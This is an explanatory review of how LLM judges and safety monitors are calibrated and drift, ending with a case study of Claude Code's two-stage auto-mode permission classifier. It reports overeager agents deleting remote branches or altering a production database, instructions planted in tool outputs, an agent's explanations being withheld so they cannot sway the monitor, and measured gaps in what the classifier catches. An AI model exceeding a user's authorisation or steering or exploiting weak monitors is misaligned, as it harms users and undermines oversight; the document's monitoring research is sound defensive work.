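Most LLM judges are overconfident. All six of Hu's models were, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of the judges it tested was well above their accuracy. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes judges of search results that preferred a different passage when the two passages swapped places, yet gave each choice a high probability.

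In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Larger models do better but still overstate their confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of those it rated 100.

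Guard models are somewhat better calibrated on average. Hu found an average ECE of 0.13 for four guard models and 0.205 for the general models, leaving out benchmarks that overlapped with the guards' training data. But a guard can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers compared but made a relatively large share of its mistakes with more than 90% confidence.

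Studies disagree on whether verbalized confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE for all six models Hu tested. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the two were about equal on exam questions in English, but verbalized confidence was worse in African languages, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43 for token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which method is better calibrated can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

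The evidence on ranking is more consistent. Token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones better in all six of Hu's models and in both language groups in the African-language study. Operators who plan to choose a cut-off from measured error rates should normally use token probabilities if they can get them. Those who can't should keep the format of the verbalized score fixed, because *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's confidence depended on whether the prompt asked for a number or a label such as "fairly confident".

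### Scores after reasoning

Reasoning before the verdict usually makes a judge more accurate, but it can make the token probabilities much less useful as scores. Chegini and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text and compared its scores with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it lowered recall from 40% to 14%.

To find out why, they stopped the model at successive points in its reasoning and measured the probability that it would answer "unsafe". For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. Across the texts the model wrongly flagged, the average probability rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Once a model has written out an argument that a text is unsafe, it will almost certainly answer "unsafe", even if the argument is weak. The score then measures how firmly the reasoning reached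 a conclusion and is a poor guide to whether the case was close.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found an even more extreme case in a guard model for images and text. When the model used reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, and limiting false positives to 1% cut its recall to about a tenth of its usual level. A version that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3% and a smooth range of scores.

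The effect may depend on how developers train the model to reason. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that scores on scientific questions clustered at the extremes in gpt-oss and Magistral, but less so in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Outsiders often can't check this for commercial models. For example, Hu could not get token probabilities for GPT-5.4 mini because OpenAI's service does not provide them.

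Reasoning had the opposite effect on verbalized scores, raising QwQ-32B's average recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 10% to 15.5%. Token probabilities still had higher recall, at 17% with reasoning and 31% without it. Chegini and colleagues combined the strengths of both modes by averaging the token scores with and without reasoning. In a test of whether the supplied documents supported answers about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives was 27% without reasoning, 71% with reasoning and 79% with the average.

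They also added a verbalized threshold to the prompt, telling the reasoning models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain, and kept the cut-off in code. On ToxicChat, a dataset of user messages, this raised recall from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another open-weight model. The code adjusted the cut-off to keep false positives at 1% in every case, so the improvement can't have come from a stricter threshold. The added instruction made the scores better at separating the most clearly unsafe texts from harmless ones. It helped the same models much less when they ran without reasoning, although they still did better overall that way at this false-positive rate.

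### Recalibrating on labelled cases

An operator with labelled cases can correct the scores. If the judge uses only a few values, a lookup table is enough. In the example with 1,000 actions, the code would replace 0.80 with 0.40 and 0.95 with 0.88. Each value needs enough labelled cases, since a share estimated from ten cases could easily be off by 20 or 30 percentage points.

Temperature scaling needs less data because it fits a single number, T, and divides the log-odds by it. Each probability p becomes

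σ(logit(p) / T).

A probability of 99% becomes 76% if T is 4 and 62% if T is 9, while a probability of 50% never changes. Hu's models needed a T between 2.7 and 9.0, which shows how overconfident their token probabilities were. The correction reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Sun and colleagues found that about 40 labelled cases were enough to fit T.

Temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%, so it changes none of a judge's verdicts at the default cut-off. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless texts after Hu had corrected its scores. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which can correct a judge that leans towards flagging. But with a d′ of 0.40, Llama would remain a poor judge at any cut-off. The formula Kudum and colleagues used to combine two models' scores extends Platt scaling.

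Neither kind of scaling changes the order of the cases (as long as the log-odds keep their sign) or creates new levels. A judge with six distinct scores still has six afterwards, and cases that reasoning has pushed to exactly 0 or 1 stay there. But scaling can reveal differences that rounding had hidden. Between 65% and 94% of the token-based confidence scores that Sun and colleagues collected were above 0.99. When they tried cut-offs in steps of 0.005, GPT-4o-mini could decide at most 5% of cases automatically with an error rate of 5% or less. After temperature scaling had spread the scores out, it could decide 63 to 75% with the same steps. Cut-offs with enough decimal places would have achieved this without scaling, so operators should store token probabilities unrounded.

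Corrected scores are also tied to the mix of cases. Half of Hu's texts were harmful, whereas a deployed monitor may see one bad action in a hundred or fewer. If π₀ is the share of bad cases in the labelled set and π the share in deployment, the odds need a further correction:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If 90% of cases with a given score are bad when half of all cases are bad, only about 8% of cases with that score will be bad when one in a hundred of all cases is. This assumes that the bad and harmless cases in deployment each resemble their counterparts in the labelled set. Under the same assumption, recall and the false-positive rate at a given cut-off stay the same, which is another reason to choose cut-offs from measured error rates.

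### Sampling temperature as a control

Temperature scaling changes a score after the model has produced it. Sampling temperature affects which words the model chooses as it writes, and is a poor way to control strictness.

Suppose a monitor writes a one-word verdict and, at a temperature of 1, flags one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Near a temperature of 0, it always flags the first and never the second. At a temperature of 2, it flags the first 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Raising the temperature makes the monitor less reliable without making it stricter, because it misses more of the actions it would usually flag and flags more of those it would usually pass.

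When the model writes a longer answer, the temperature also affects what the answer is, so changing it affected more than the criterion in Cacioli's tests. For the version of Llama 3 8B without instruction training, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the criterion from −2.51 to −1.43 and the area under the ROC curve from 0.75 to 0.86, but reduced the share of right answers from 59% to 34%. The area grew because higher temperatures spread out the probabilities of the model's answers, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

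Cacioli also tried to move the criterion with system prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers. The cautious prompt changed the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made the two instruction-trained models refuse to answer 8 to 11% of the questions.

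## Whether the setting survives a paraphrase or a new model

Operators edit their prompts to add an exception or shorten the text, and they move to a new model when the provider retires the old one. Either change can shift a prompted judge's error rates, even if the sentence that sets the strictness stays the same.

### Rewordings that should change nothing

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items, each under two instructions that were worded differently but meant to ask the same thing. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a request to answer yes or no. Each judge also received the same instruction twice. The effect of rewording is how much less often a judge agrees with itself across two wordings than across two runs of one wording. This comparison excludes changes that a rerun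 would have produced anyway.

| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| The same ratings, split into 1–3 and 4–5 | Low or high | 7.4 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 |

(The averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a rerun.)

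On the factual task, which is the most like a monitor's, the loss ranged from about 1 point for Gemma 4 31B to 14 for Magistral Small, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 3. When code applies a cut-off to a five-point score (second row of the table), most one-point changes don't cross the cut-off, but rewording still changes about 7% of the decisions. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions were equivalent.

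Agreement doesn't measure the direction of a change. If 6% of a monitor's verdicts change and they all go from "safe" to "unsafe", the flag rate rises by six points. If the changes split evenly between the two directions, the flag rate stays the same but the monitor flags different cases. Agreement also understates small shifts that affect every case. For a yes/no judge that flags a case with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the formula given by Bellibatlu and colleagues reduces to an expected drop in agreement of (p − q)². If a judge became 10 points more likely to flag every case, agreement would fall by only one point.

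Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used majority votes to reduce the noise from reruns. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed with the prompt on 2 of the 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 3 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. In a larger set of 29 questions, a majority of 20 runs matched a majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so reruns alone would explain perhaps one of the five changes. But the second prompt also included an instruction to work step by step, so it was more than a paraphrase. The answers in each pair were also deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on clearer cases should change less.

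Reversing a question has a larger effect on some models. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether a text had a property and whether it lacked it, for example "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?". A judge contradicted itself if it gave the same answer to both. The four tasks covered truthfulness, jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden help from a model), toxicity and grammar.

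GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.8% of items on average, but on 10.7% of the jailbreak items. Llama 3.2 1B did so on 66% of items. Qwen 2.5 14B had a rate of 4% on grammar and 71% on toxicity, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. These rates include any changes that rerunning the same prompt would have caused. The Llama models leaned towards answering yes and OpenAI's models towards no. A monitor that leans towards no will flag less if the prompt asks "Is this action harmful?" and more if it asks "Is this action safe?".

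*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), as summarised in *JudgeSense*, argues that the scoring method causes some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. Many tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers or require an exact match, so a model can lose marks for giving the right answer in an unexpected form. It also argues that having an LLM judge grade the answers makes the results much steadier. This is a good objection to some tests of models that answer questions, but it applies less to a judge choosing between two labels, because there the verdict itself changes.

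The format of the reply still matters. One Claude Sonnet judge in *JudgeSense* refused 25% of the relevance items and gave unusable answers to another 22%. If a monitor's code treats every unusable reply as a flag, a rewording that breaks the format will make the monitor look stricter.

### How large a deliberate change must be

Weng and colleagues tested deliberate and accidental changes to a policy's wording on the same judges of agent behaviour. The accidental rewrites altered the syntax, swapped synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that they kept the policy's meaning. They still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for simple reruns. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four small models. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

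The deliberate switch from a strict policy to a lenient one changed at least 32% of verdicts in every model. By these figures, the smallest deliberate effect was more than three times the largest accidental one, although Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in strength. A large change of policy therefore stands out from the noise, but a small adjustment may not. Operators need to make small adjustments if prompt wording is to replace a threshold.

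Suppose an operator adds "flag only clear violations" to a monitor's prompt, and the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 3%. If edits that aren't meant to change strictness typically move the rate by two or three percentage points, the operator can't tell whether the meaning of the new sentence caused the fall. A colleague who later tidies up another paragraph of the prompt could also reverse the fall without noticing. The new sentence is usable as a strictness setting only if it changes the rate by more than such edits do.

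To check whether the setting survives a paraphrase, the operator can write five paraphrases of the prompt and test each with and without the new sentence. If the sentence had no effect and each difference were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the intended direction only 1 time in 32. The spread in results across the paraphrases shows how much an ordinary edit could change the rate. Testing several versions also guards against relying on a sentence whose effect is very different in another prompt, as happened with the rule for doubtful papers in Joos and colleagues' screening study.

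Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model from educational testing to separate strictness from skill across wordings. The probability that a judge gives a case a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here θ is the quality of the case, which is the same for every wording. Each wording has its own α, how sharply it separates good cases from bad ones, and its own βₖ, the quality at which a case has an even chance of scoring k or more. If α is 2 and a rewording raises βₖ from 0 to 0.5, a case with a quality of 0.5 scores k or more 50% of the time instead of 73%. Only the strictness has changed; a lower α would mean the judge had become worse at telling cases apart. Choi and colleagues apply this analysis to small edits such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. They treat a full rewording as a new instrument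 that needs its own test.

### When the material changes the strictness

The operating point can change even when the prompt doesn't, because the text under review also affects the criterion. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant audits, the models rejected correct recommendations more often when the assistant described its checking in more detail. The longest description had eight steps, including a claim to have rechecked the requirement that the faulty recommendations violated.

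Much of the excess rejection came from the way the prompt displayed the evidence. In the main condition, the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and models gave this as the reason for about 60% of their false rejections. They stopped giving this reason when each review was labelled with its restaurant, but false rejections still rose with the length of the description in the three open-weight models.

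| Model | Unlabelled reviews: no description → longest | Labelled reviews: no description → longest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |

With labels, about half of the remaining wrong rejections came from judges that treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met. A longer description lists more things to confirm. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed no clear increase in either condition.

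A detailed description cut the share of errors the models missed from 1.4% to zero, but it also led them to reject more correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with equal numbers of correct and faulty recommendations, the extra false rejections are worth accepting only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection.

A cut-off on the judge's confidence would not have fixed the worst case. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, so a cut-off could have filtered out some of its mistakes.

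Checking and repairing another solution earlier in the same conversation can shift the criterion the other way. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open-weight models check solutions to mathematics problems. In some runs, the conversation already showed the model checking and repairing a different solution. This lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length. The rate fell in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings.

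The criterion moved in every combination. The researchers found no reliable change in d′, but their test was only half as sensitive to a change in d′ as to a change in the criterion. The shift probably helped here by reducing false alarms, since 82% of the 50 false alarms they read were plain mistakes by the model. On another task, the same leniency could let real errors through.

For one model, Qwen3.6-35B, the earlier repair episode lowered the false-alarm rate by 3.6 points, more than the strongest explicit instruction to be lenient did. That instruction lowered it by 1.8 points, which could have been chance. An operator can avoid this kind of accidental drift by giving the monitor a fresh context for every case, unless the monitor needs the history to understand the action.

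### The same prompt on a new model

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) used a case study of toxicity detection to show that an existing prompt can perform worse after a provider updates the model, which providers often did without notice. They called for regression testing, in which developers rerun a fixed set of cases after each change, but argued that ordinary software tests would need adapting because the same prompt can give different answers from one run to the next.

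Recent version changes have had large effects. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 frontier models review papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2027. Of 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) rated 62% as acceptable, while Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rated only 10% as acceptable. Opus 5.5 accepted no paper that Opus 4.6 had rejected. The difference was about as large between Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated 68% of 60 papers as acceptable, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which rated 15% as acceptable.

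Guo then tried to close the gap by changing the instructions. In one sentence of the main prompt, Guo told the model that most submissions are not accepted and asked it not to inflate or deflate its scores. The next table shows the share of papers that each model rated acceptable in a smaller sample of 22 to 24 papers. Human reviewers rated these papers acceptable in 31% of their reviews.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
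|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82% | 12% |
| Without the sentence about scoring | 95% | 21% |
| With a stated acceptance rate of 30% instead | 92% | 12% |
| Main prompt, with a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% |

When told to rate roughly the top 30% as acceptable, neither Opus 4.6 nor Opus 5.5 came near 30%. Changing the instructions shifted the share a model rated acceptable by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two models was never less than 43. An operator who had adjusted the wording for Opus 4.6 would have had to redo it for Opus 5.5.

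Part of the change came from the content of the newer model's critiques. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both models' critiques and had the models rate the critiques without seeing the papers. Replacing the older model's critiques with the newer model's lowered the share of acceptable ratings by 35 percentage points. When the critiques were rewritten to keep only the technical content, the difference was still 24 percentage points. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, and a third model judged more than 80% of each model's listed weaknesses to be supported by the paper. Even if an instruction to require more evidence restored the old acceptance rate, it would not restore the old verdicts on individual papers.

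These acceptance rates don't show whether Opus 5.5 is too strict or Opus 4.6 too lenient, and ICLR does not announce its decisions until 16 December 2026. Measuring recall and false-positive rates separately requires cases with known answers. Chen and colleagues had such cases and tested two neighbouring versions of Opus on them. With unlabelled reviews and no description of the checking, Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 22% of the correct recommendations and Opus 4.7 rejected 26%. Both caught at least 94% of the planted errors. The four-point difference is less than one of the study's 19 tasks could account for. Yet on the conference papers, the acceptance rate fell from 82% to 46% between the same two versions. A version change can barely affect results on one task and greatly change them on another, so published comparisons are a poor substitute for a test on the operator's own cases.

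Models from different families can differ even more. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study, three models given the same prompt and no earlier conversation had false-alarm rates of 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1%. The six open-weight models Hu tested also differed widely in recall and false-positive rate.

A new model version can be stricter or more lenient than the last. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores across five version changes and found that severity shifted every time, in no consistent direction. Agreement with human scores also improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but worsened from 4.5 to 4.6.

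Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, also found shifts in both directions when models scored research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. An operator therefore can't assume that the next version will be stricter.

### Whether a cut-off on a score transfers better

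A fixed numerical cut-off does not transfer reliably to a new model either. When Guo asked only for each paper's percentile among all submissions and its chance of acceptance, Opus 4.6 gave a median percentile of 65 and Opus 5.5 gave 41. A cut-off at the 50th percentile would therefore pass more than half of the papers with the older model and fewer than half with the newer one.

The two versions' rankings were more consistent than their ratings, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentiles on 57 papers. Guo therefore tried a separate cut-off for each version, so that each accepted its own top 30%. The two Opus versions then agreed on 46.5 of 56 papers on average (there were ties), compared with 32 when each used its own ratings. The Gemini versions agreed on 50 of 60, up from 27. Agreement with the human reviewers did not clearly improve.

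This method needs only a batch of recent unlabelled cases, so an operator can use it on the day a new model arrives. But it fixes the share of cases that the monitor flags. If the share of bad actions has doubled since the last adjustment, the method will raise the cut-off, and the flag rate won't show the change. With labelled cases, the operator can avoid this problem by choosing the new cut-off from the measured recall and false-positive rate.

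Adjusting the cut-off also assumes that the new model still ranks cases in roughly the same order. Zhang and Yang found three different kinds of change:

- With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, most of the change was in the general level of the scores. The two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and a correction fitted to 48 reference proposals reduced this to 19%.
- Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. Adding or subtracting a constant can't reproduce that. The newer model was also much better at separating sound reference proposals from flawed ones, so an operator would do better to choose a new cut-off than to recreate the old scores.
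- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and its lists of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones, but no cut-off could make use of this. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. On a set of code reviews, the same model had no such problem.

If the monitor outputs a score, the operator still has to retest it after a paraphrase or a change of model, but the retest takes less work because one run over labelled cases is enough to choose a new cut-off.

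### Keeping a setting in place

The simplest protection is to request a dated version of the model instead of the newest one. This only delays the switch to a new model, because providers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. Zhang and Yang also note that a dated version from a commercial service is a weaker guarantee than a downloaded model, whose weights the operator can keep unchanged.

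The software around the model also needs to stay the same. In Guo's study, replacing the system prompt of Anthropic's coding tool with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50. Agreement between its coherence ratings on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. An operator should therefore test a monitor in the same software that will run it, with the same reasoning and temperature settings.

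Rerunning a regression set of labelled cases can catch shifts caused by any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. It also helps explain a sudden rise in flags. If the monitor now flags old cases it used to pass, the monitor has changed. If its verdicts on those cases are the same, the agents' behaviour or the mix of tasks has probably changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this question by making two known changes to a judge, swapping in a smaller model and, separately, keeping the original model but giving it a harsher prompt.

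Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use, with three checks in order:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score still vary? | More than half the cases get one score, or sound and flawed cases are less than 0.3 standard deviations apart | Do not deploy |
| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than either does with its own rerun | Rescore the cases or keep the old judge |
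| Has the general level moved? | More than 10% of cases change sides at the cut-off | Adjust the scores on the reference cases |

They set these limits after seeing some of their data. When they applied the limits to two version changes in commercial models, the audit recommended adjusting the scores both times.

An audit this small can catch a collapse or a large shift, but a monitor with a low false-positive rate needs more cases. At a rate of 1%, 100 harmless cases produce one flag on average, and the audit would not detect a doubling. With 1,000 harmless cases, a doubling raises the count from about ten flags to about 20. Comparing the verdicts case by case helps, because ten new flags with none removed are very unlikely to arise by chance.

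Using several prompts makes a monitor depend less on the exact wording of any one. It also lets the operator adjust the threshold in code, by flagging a case when at least one, two or three of five prompts flag it. If each prompt had a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16%, and their mistakes were independent, requiring three flags out of five would give a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

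In practice the gain is much smaller, because paraphrases run on one model make many of the same mistakes. The number of votes required affects only the cases on which the prompts disagree. If two prompts agree on 95% of cases, moving from "flag if both do" to "flag if either does" changes the decision on the other 5%. These shared mistakes may also be why combining ten paraphrases usually failed to improve the ranking in Sun and colleagues' tests.

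Asking every prompt about every case is also wasteful. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, work out when another opinion is worth its cost. They treat each combination of model and prompt as a noisy measuring instrument. After some answers have come in, let q be the estimated probability that the case is bad. Stopping now and choosing the likelier verdict gives an error probability of min(q, 1 − q). The best achievable loss from this point, V, is

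V = min{ min(q, 1 − q), minᵢ [λcᵢ + E(Vᵢ)] },

where cᵢ is the cost of asking instrument i, λ says how much a unit of cost matters compared with an error, and E(Vᵢ) is the expected loss after hearing that instrument's answer. The system asks another question only when the second term is smaller. Clear cases therefore end quickly, and cases on which the instruments disagree get more attention.

On seven tasks, including one on safety, this gave better accuracy for the money than choosing one model per case or trying models in a fixed order. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so an operator who weighs them differently would have to replace min(q, 1 − q) with the expected loss of the better decision. The estimates behind q come from labelled cases and would have to be redone for a new model version.

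Pooling paraphrases gives little protection against a new model version, because all the prompts switch to it at once. Models from several providers would not all change at once, but they share many errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

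## Claude Code auto mode and its two-stage classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each edit or command. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many users had stopped reading them. Anyone who found the requests tiresome could run the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or turn off permission checks.

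In Claude Code's auto mode, an LLM judge allows or blocks risky actions before they run. Anthropic describes the judge in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of 25 March 2026. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer. Anthropic's judge works in two stages, and the two prompts differ only in their last instruction. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together, so we can ask how much of the difference in error rates comes from the wording.

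The monitor is mainly meant to catch overeager agents, which try to help but go further than the user would approve. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

### What the classifier reads

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows file searches and other tools that can't change anything. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo with version control. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

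The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, where an attacker may have planted instructions. On Anthropic's test set of overeager actions, the classifier performed worse when it was also given the explanations and outputs. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, much as a stricter monitor would.

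The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with slots for rules. The template explains how to work out what an action really does. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the contents of the script. The template also explains how to recognise consent. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is only a question. The slots list what the classifier should trust, what it should block and which exceptions it should make. The default list had more than 20 block rules, covering actions such as force-pushing (overwriting a repository's history) and disabling logs.

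Users write their own entries in ordinary prose. Anthropic's current documentation divides the block rules into two lists. Hard denials, such as the rule against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says. Soft denials don't apply when a listed exception covers the action or the user asks for that exact action. Users can make the classifier less strict by adding an exception or a trusted destination, or stricter by adding a denial. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the file of project instructions that programmers write for the agent, so a sentence added there to guide the agent can also change the classifier's verdicts.

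Most of these entries change what counts as a violation rather than how much evidence is needed to find one. A company that lists its own storage as trusted tells the classifier that copying files there isn't a leak. The classifier can still be as strict as before about copying them anywhere else.

Anthropic has changed the default definition as well. In March, the block rules covered pushing code directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow this in the repository where the agent is working, so test labels from March no longer fit the classifier.

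### Error rates with one stage and with two

The stage 1 prompt ends with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer yes or no without reasoning. If the classifier answers no, the action goes ahead. If it answers yes, stage 2 reads the same input, but with a last instruction to reason carefully, and decides whether to block the action. Since the rest of the prompt is the same, the system can reuse most of the computation from stage 1.

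Anthropic measured the classifier's false positives on tool calls from its own employees' sessions. It also tested the classifier on overeager actions and data leaks. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The data leaks were synthetic, and many were disguised.

| | False positives (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic leaks) |
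|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A false positive usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands over to the user. A session would reach 20 false blocks after an average of about 235 harmless calls with stage 1 alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

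Combining the false-positive rates with the misses on overeager actions gives a d′ of about 2.9 for stage 1 and 3.6 for the two stages together, while c rises from about −0.07 to 0.85. With the leaks instead, d′ rises from about 3.5 to 4.2 and c from −0.36 to 0.54. In both cases, the full system requires much more evidence than stage 1 alone before it blocks an action, and it also seems to separate dangerous actions from harmless ones better.

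The d′ values are less reliable than they look because the harmless and dangerous cases come from different datasets. Most everyday tool calls are probably easy to recognise as harmless, so d′ would be lower if the harmless actions resembled the dangerous ones.

The overeager set is also very small, with only 52 actions. A miss rate of 17% is about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% for stage 1 isn't a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs.) Anthropic tuned stage 1 on this set, so its miss rate may be higher on new cases.

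### How much the wording contributed

Stage 2 can only release actions that stage 1 has flagged. According to the published rates, it released about 95% of the flagged harmless calls, 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged leaks. This is far more selective than releasing flagged actions at random, but a numerical threshold would also be selective, because it would release the least suspicious actions first.

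Suppose stage 1 produced a score, and Anthropic raised the threshold until only 0.4% of harmless calls were blocked. If the two bell curves were equally wide, stage 1 would then miss about 41% of the overeager actions, compared with the 17% that the two stages missed together. But if the ROC curve had a slope of 0.6, as it did for the airport screeners, stage 1 would miss about 23%, which is within the margin of error of the 17%. With the same slope, it would miss about 9% of the leaks, compared with the 5.7% that Anthropic measured on a much larger set. The leaks are therefore better evidence that stage 2 improves the judgment as well as moving the criterion.

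Even so, the improvement can't be attributed to the prompt wording alone, because three things change between the two rows of the table. The final instruction no longer favours blocking, the model reasons before it answers, and the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The last change would reduce both mistaken and correct blocks even if the two stages had identical prompts. For example, if a judge flags a borderline action half the time, two independent runs would both flag it only a quarter of the time.

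Separating these effects would take a different experiment, in which Anthropic ran both instructions on every case, each with and without reasoning, and recorded each version's verdict. The effect of the wording would be the difference between the two instructions' verdicts when the amount of reasoning is the same. The published table has no figures for stage 2 alone, so we don't know how it would have judged the actions that stage 1 let through.

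Stage 1 is also well suited to a numerical threshold. It answers with a single token, and Anthropic runs the model, so Anthropic could apply a cut-off to the probability of "yes". The engineering post does not mention testing this.

### Misses that rewording did not fix

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might have taken a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

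It gave no error rates for these attempts. One would expect this outcome if the rewrites mainly moved the criterion. An instruction to demand clearer consent would stop some unwanted force-pushes, but also some that users wanted.

An independent test found the same weakness, but more severe. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests were often vague, and the things the agent was allowed to touch were next to similar things it was not allowed to touch. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague had a job with nearly the same name.

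The classifier reviewed 160 actions in this test. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). That corresponds to a d′ of about −0.06, so the classifier could not tell the two apart on these cases. Another 93 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, and 51 of those were unauthorised.

Ji and colleagues also varied the stakes. Over all 253 actions, moving from low-impact targets, such as development jobs, to high-impact ones, such as production jobs, raised the share of unauthorised actions blocked from 12% to 25%, but it also raised the share of authorised actions blocked from 9% to 35%. Higher stakes made the monitor stricter but no better at finding actions that exceeded the user's instructions.

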